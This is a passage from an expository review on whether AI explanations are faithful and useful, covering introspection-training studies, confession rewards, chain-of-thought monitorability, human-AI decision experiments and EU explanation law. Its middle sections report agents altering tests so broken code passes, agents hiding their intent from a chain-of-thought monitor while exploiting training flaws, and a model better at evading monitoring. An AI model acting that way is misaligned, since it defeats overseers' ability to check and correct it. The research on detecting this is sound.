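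Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because it kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. But the translator could keep the answer while replacing all of the solver's reasoning, so this does not show that its text is faithful to that reasoning. Its solutions are closer to Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations. Kim and Lee noticed that the solutions became shorter and better structured during training, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

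### Training on reports whose truth is known

Researchers can safely reward true explanations when they already know the truth. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such cases by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, randomly chosen preferences.

They invented 100 tasks in which the model chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options in each task differed in five features, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. An option's score was

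ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + ω₃*o*₃ + ω₄*o*₄ + ω₅*o*₅,

where ω is a feature's weight and *o* is the option's value for that feature, adjusted to a common scale. The character always preferred the option with the higher score. The models trained on 5,000 of these choices but never saw the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used statistics to estimate the weights it applied. In separate conversations, they asked it to consider a choice and report only how heavily it weighed each feature. The model couldn't look back at its choices to work out the weights, and it couldn't guess them by common sense because they were random.

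One task was to choose a central vacuum system for Jason Bourne. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model's actual weights with the ones it states. The second column shows how much more of each feature system A has than system B.

| Feature | A minus B | Actual weight | Actual effect | Stated weight | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | −0.5 | 80 | −40 | 50 | −25 |
| Noise | 0.1 | −40 | −4 | −30 | −3 |
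| Dirt capacity | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 70 | 42 |
| Hose reach | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtration | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | −40 | −8 |
| Total | | | −10 | | 6 |

The actual total is negative, so the model chooses B, but someone who believed its stated weights would expect it to choose A. The stated weights correctly reflect the model's preference for strong suction and little noise, but they greatly exaggerate the importance of dirt capacity and leave out hose reach.

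Plunkett and colleagues measured accuracy with the correlation *r*, which is 1 if the stated weights rise and fall exactly in step with the actual ones and about 0 if they are unrelated. For actual weights *x* and stated weights *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*,

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

In the example, *x̄* = 20 and *ȳ* = 10, so *r* = 5,300/√(9,800 × 9,400), or about 0.55. The researchers calculated *r* over all 500 weights together and got similar values, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without the new preferences could not guess the weights, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

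Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The share of the variation that the reports account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 25–30% to about 55%. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also helped with preferences the researchers had not planted. For 100 new characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. This matters because developers mostly want to know about preferences they didn't choose. But all the tests involved weighing features, so the study does not show that the training would help a model explain a mathematical proof or a plan.

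Training the models to report on their choices took few examples, 50 at a time in the main experiment, but working out what the correct reports were took thousands of choices. Plunkett and colleagues report no test of whether the training made the models worse at other tasks.

It is also unclear how the models were able to report their weights correctly. A model's report might draw on the process that makes its decisions, or on a separate fact about its preferences that it learned while learning to act on them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) concludes that the experiment leaves both possibilities open. If the fact is stored separately, later training could change the preferences but not the fact, which would make the report false.

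In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters and looked for differences inside the network. Long training on choices alone could produce accurate reports. As training continued, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words may be better able to use them. In models with accurate reports, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the network. If this holds more widely, researchers could check whether a report is likely to be faithful without knowing the right answer, but the evidence so far comes only from this restricted setting.

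### Learning to predict the results of experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a network: what a pattern in its internal activity represents, what would happen if someone replaced part of that activity, and which parts of the input affected its answer. They found the true answers by experimenting on the network, so they did not have to plant preferences.

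For the last kind, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, then removed it and recorded whether the answer changed. A model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right for 8.9% of questions when predicting its own answers. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same questions to predict Qwen3-8B's answers, reached 58.1%.

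On questions about replacing internal activity, Qwen3-8B improved from 5% to 64%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues compared the same two models on predicting the effects of prompt edits and found no such advantage.

Imitating itself may help a model more on some tests than on others. To predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without a hint, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B can work out its own answer. This would give it an advantage over Llama-3.1-8B even if it had no information about why the hint mattered. Questions about replacing internal activity are harder to answer this way, and the advantage on them was about 10 percentage points instead of 25. Llama-3.1-8B described its own internal patterns better than Qwen3-8B did, by a margin that ranged from small to large depending on the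 kind of pattern. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, described them about as well, so part of the advantage may come from having a similar network.

The training needed tens of thousands of examples, and the researchers had to run experiments on the network to produce the answers for them. Models learned to describe themselves faster than they learned to describe other models. With 0.8% of the data on internal patterns, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance in describing itself, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B describing Llama-3.1-8B.

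Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy, so the trained model explains an earlier version of itself. They also warn that better self-descriptions might lead people to trust a model too much, and say that people should always check these descriptions against experiments when the stakes are high.

### A confession with its own reward

A model that has done something wrong usually has an incentive to leave it out of its explanation. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program but instead changes the tests so that the broken program passes. If the whole response receives a single grade, admitting this could lower that grade.

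According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in 2025 by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarding the confession's honesty independently of how well the model had done the task. The agent in the example would keep the grade its program received and earn a further reward for admitting that it had changed the tests. *Split Personality Training* says that models trained this way rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

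The grader still has to recognise an honest confession. It can check a confession about what the agent did against a record of the agent's actions, which would show the altered tests. Checking the agent's explanation of why it altered them is much harder, so a separate reward does not by itself solve the problem of rationalisation.

A model trained to confess has to generate extra text whenever it adds a confession to an answer. Because the same network learns both to do the task and to confess, honesty training could also make it worse at the task, although *Split Personality Training* presents this as a theoretical risk, not a measured loss. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model does its task, so training it cannot change how the model behaves on that task.

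Another way to train a model to report honestly is to start with statements that are easy to check. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to say truthfully whether the answer it had just given was correct, using 770 examples made from 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. If such results hold up, developers would not need a correct example of every kind of admission they want.

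### Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

Developers can also avoid grading the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to make it look good. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model read an agent's reasoning to catch it exploiting flaws in its training objective. When training put too much pressure on the reasoning, the agent learned to hide its intention and kept exploiting the flaws. Plunkett and colleagues say researchers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage deception.

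Such training risks removing the evidence of what influenced a decision without removing the influence. In the loan example, penalising every mention of the postcode would make the model's reasoning look fairer without making its decisions fairer.

Laboratories have sometimes graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI had a policy against this but later found that it had done so while training some released models. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which praised its openness in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar mistakes. It adds that Anthropic did not then rely much on readable reasoning in its published risk assessment, so preserving it was not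 a top priority.

Leaving the reasoning alone has a drawback too. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their first model only for correct answers, and people struggled to check what it wrote. A developer who wants both informative reasoning and a readable answer may therefore need two texts, as Kirchner and colleagues proposed. The model would reason without any reward for how the reasoning looks, and a translator would then rewrite it for the reader. This would take extra computing, and the reader would still need the original reasoning to find out what the translation had changed.

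Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training on reports with known answers might make a model's chain of thought more faithful without anyone grading the chain of thought, though they had not tested this.

### How legible is reasoning in 2026?

Results from late 2025 were encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several of the most advanced models scored high on difficult tests.

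Neither measure establishes faithfulness, and the ratings also depend on the rater. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can seem coherent at each step while omitting something only a strong model could fill in. A strong model rating such text might not notice a gap that would leave a weaker reader stuck.

By September 2026, the trend had worsened for at least one leading developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The documentation OpenAI published with Astra calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra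 model*.

This means a reader can infer less from what the model leaves out. If a model would almost certainly have written down an improper motive, its absence from the text is good evidence that the motive played no part. That evidence becomes weaker as the model becomes less likely to write the motive down. Astra's reasoning may still describe its calculations well, but a reader has less reason to assume that it mentions everything important.

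These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show how often its reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in its reasoning. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to examine a model without relying on its chain of thought.

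Checking the text that models produce also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning because of how developers build them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models that reason in internal numbers instead of words would limit what people can see, even if nobody trained them to hide anything. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing the next word.

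The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

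## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

In many experiments, explanations have made people agree with a system more often without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. People do ask for explanations, and designers do the extra work of providing them partly because they expect people to make better decisions as a result.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 were Stanford faculty or local physicians who had not. They rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The average ratings included:

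| The program should | Rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

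In Teach and Shortliffe's study, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for a diagnostic program, well above never being wrong. The researchers concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were very accurate. Physicians who took a course became more demanding afterwards, but ranked the requirements in the same order.

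Only 61 of the 149 physicians contacted outside the course replied, and most of those surveyed had ties to a university. The survey also could not show whether explanations would improve anyone's decisions.

### What it takes to beat the adviser

Researchers use the term complementary performance for cases where a person and an adviser do better together than either does alone. Suppose an adviser answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 70% correctly. If the person always follows the advice, the pair is right 80% of the time, which is no better than the adviser alone. If explanations let the person catch half the adviser's errors without rejecting any correct advice, the person corrects 10 of the adviser's 20 errors in 100 questions, and the pair gets 90 right.

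If the questions have many possible answers, the person also has to find the right one after noticing an error. Someone who succeeds 70% of the time would correct only 7 of the 10, and the pair would get 87 right.

People also reject good advice. Let *c* be the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and *f* the share of correct advice. For yes/no questions, the pair's accuracy is

0.8 × (1 − *f*) + 0.2 × *c*.

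This exceeds 80% only if *c* is more than four times *f*, because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice. To exceed 80%, someone who catches half the errors must reject fewer than one in eight correct answers.

An explanation can also change what people accept without changing how often they are right. Suppose an AI's advice on yes-or-no questions is correct 80% of the time, and that without explanations, someone rejects 50% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice. The person's final answers are right 0.72 + 0.10 = 82% of the time. If persuasive explanations make the person accept more of both kinds of advice, so that the rejection rates fall to 30% and 5%, accuracy is 0.76 + 0.06, which is still 82%.

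### Explanations that increase agreement

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but they used an AI that was much better than people at the task. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would have done better by always following the AI.

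Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the review tasks, people earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

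For the reviews, most explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, according to the approximation method LIME. On beer reviews, people working without the AI were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

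The totals combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes without help. One version of the explanations also highlighted evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. This made people follow uncertain advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

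The exam explanations were short arguments, some for wrong answers, that the researchers had based on a preparation book. They had nothing to do with how the AI chose its answers, so that part of the experiment tested rationalisations. The highlighted words came from an attempt to describe the AI's own process, but they helped people no more than the exam explanations did.

People still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with phrases chosen by one of the researchers, compared with 57% when it came with only the AI's confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so user ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions.

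Explanations written by language models are more fluent than a set of highlighted words, but this does not seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. Three of the four groups in each task also read its explanations, which were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

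The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but they made people follow GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones. GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be even harder to notice.

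Understanding a model better does not necessarily change people's decisions either. In a 2025 study described by Marusich and colleagues, Martens and others used a language model to turn the SHAP values of a prediction's features into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases and often understood the model's reasoning much better. But the stories did not affect how often readers' decisions agreed with the AI's.

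*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. About half the experiments included explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. However, an average can hide differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the best support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and how well they recover from the AI's errors.

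### When people can see the whole model

Rudin's proposal to use readable models removes any doubt about whether an explanation is faithful, because users can see the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the calculation helps people, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results.

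In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same flats. Four groups also saw a model's predictions, which were the same for every group. The model used either two features or eight, and its calculation was either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see how a two-feature model calculated its predictions were best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with a hidden calculation. On ordinary flats, all the groups with a model would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

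The last two flats were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this calculation corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The researchers had invented that flat, so it had no true price. The other unusual flat was real and had two bathrooms, and people who saw the calculation also estimated its price less accurately. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave similar results.

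The calculation probably distracted people from the flat. In another experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the calculation. People were also better at correcting the visible models when they had made their own estimates before seeing any model.

These participants were members of the public who priced one flat after another and had little reason to study the model. The engineers who improved predictions for New York's electrical grid had time to investigate odd results and correct the data. A readable model may therefore help people who maintain a system more than people who use its advice.

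### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer, and that most fail to help because they don't allow this. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. But if it predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors it weighed most heavily, the judge still doesn't know whether the prediction is correct.

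The maze resembles an NP problem, in which the AI does the hard search and the person quickly checks the result. Together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person, because the person has to solve only the mazes the AI gets wrong. However, the check may show only that a maze has a way out, not that it has none. If the AI's path goes through a wall, another path might still be valid.

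On this view, the user needs a justification they can check, and whether it is faithful hardly matters for the decision. The path would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the answer and drawn the line afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help someone debug a system or predict how well it will work in new situations.

Fok and Weld compare 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. These tasks included answering trivia questions, and in two of them people answered questions while interacting with the system. The pair did better than either alone in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence had been enough without explanations. This fits the theory well, but Fok and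 Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from checking, and tests this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, which is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong.

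The effect of an explanation depended on how much work it saved:

- On small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked less well than a highlighted path, and no better than giving only the answer. People had to match each word to a step in the maze.
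- In a small test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.
- People relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

Weighing the effort of checking against its reward explains the last result. If checking always led to the right exit, it would correct the 20% of answers that the AI gets wrong. That would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze at the higher rate, but only 0.2 cents at the lower one.

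The researchers made checking unusually reliable. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a careful user could always find the mistake. A real system may give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no visible error, and many decisions have no such clear sign of a mistake. The studies therefore show that people will use a good check if it is easy enough, but they don't show that designers can provide one for decisions about loans or prison sentences. The mathematical solutions that Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write are a more realistic example, because a reader can check each step.

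People may not like being made to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the interface forced people to think before relying on the AI, for example by making them wait for the explanation. This made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on correct advice. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### What is an explanation worth?

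Guo and colleagues use decision theory to measure how much an explanation could improve decisions, and compare this with how much it actually improves them. Their example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor has the scans and an AI's prediction, and may also get an explanation. Each combination of the doctor's choice and the patient's true condition has a score, and the value of any information is how much it raises the average score.

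They begin with an ideal reasoner who knows how every feature of a case relates to the outcome. For this reasoner, an explanation has no value. Let *R* be the best average score the reasoner can achieve with the information in brackets. If the explanation is calculated only from the case and the prediction, then

*R*(case, prediction, explanation) = *R*(case, prediction).

Explanations can help people only because people do not fully use the information they already have. Someone who could solve any maze instantly, for example, would gain nothing from a highlighted path.

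Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the ideal reasoner's score with the details of each case, minus the score without them. It is the most that better use of the details could add.
- The complementary value is the ideal reasoner's score with the details, minus the score with only the decisions that people make without explanations. It measures what people are still missing.
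- The behavioural value is people's actual average score with explanations, minus their score without them.

Suppose an ideal reasoner would be right 95% of the time with the details of each case and 50% without them. People without explanations are right 82% of the time, and so is an ideal reasoner who sees only their decisions. The theoretical value is 45 percentage points (95 − 50) and the complementary value is 13 (95 − 82). If people are still right 82% of the time with explanations, the behavioural value is 0, and they have gained none of the possible 13 points. If people had already been right 94% of the time without explanations, even a perfect explanation could have added only one point.

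When Guo and colleagues applied this method to the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, they found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. The behavioural values ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. They conclude that the method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiments.

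They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's decision improved people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7 points. In research on this task, the AI has typically been far more accurate than people, so anything that makes people trust it more will improve their decisions. Much of the apparent benefit of the real highlights may have come from this added trust rather than the reasons themselves.

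Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They argue that less direct information can also help if it leads people to use what they know. For example, a doctor who learns that the AI is unreliable might rely more on examining the patient. This is a fair objection to the claim as a general rule. But information about how often an AI is right is not a reason for a particular decision, so the example is weak support for the explanations most experiments have tested.

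The method needs many cases with known outcomes and an agreed way to score decisions. It also measures only the decision at hand, while people may want an explanation to learn from. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), 55 people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Of these, 22 could ask a computer what it would do and why, 22 could ask a humanoid robot, and 11 worked alone. Those who worked alone learned more about the task. The groups were small, and the helpers gave suggestions as well as explanations, so the suggestions may have reduced learning by letting people avoid working things out.

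### What European law requires

Most of these experiments are about people who use a system's advice to make decisions. The people a decision is about may also need an explanation so they can challenge it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every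 step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This standard requires an explanation to be faithful and understandable. A plausible story that does not reflect the assessment would fail it, and so would a complete printout of the calculation. A company can test the effect of one change by rerunning the assessment. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the result can be much harder, as Barceló and colleagues proved for neural networks.

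Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed, but people may find the right hard to use until those duties apply.
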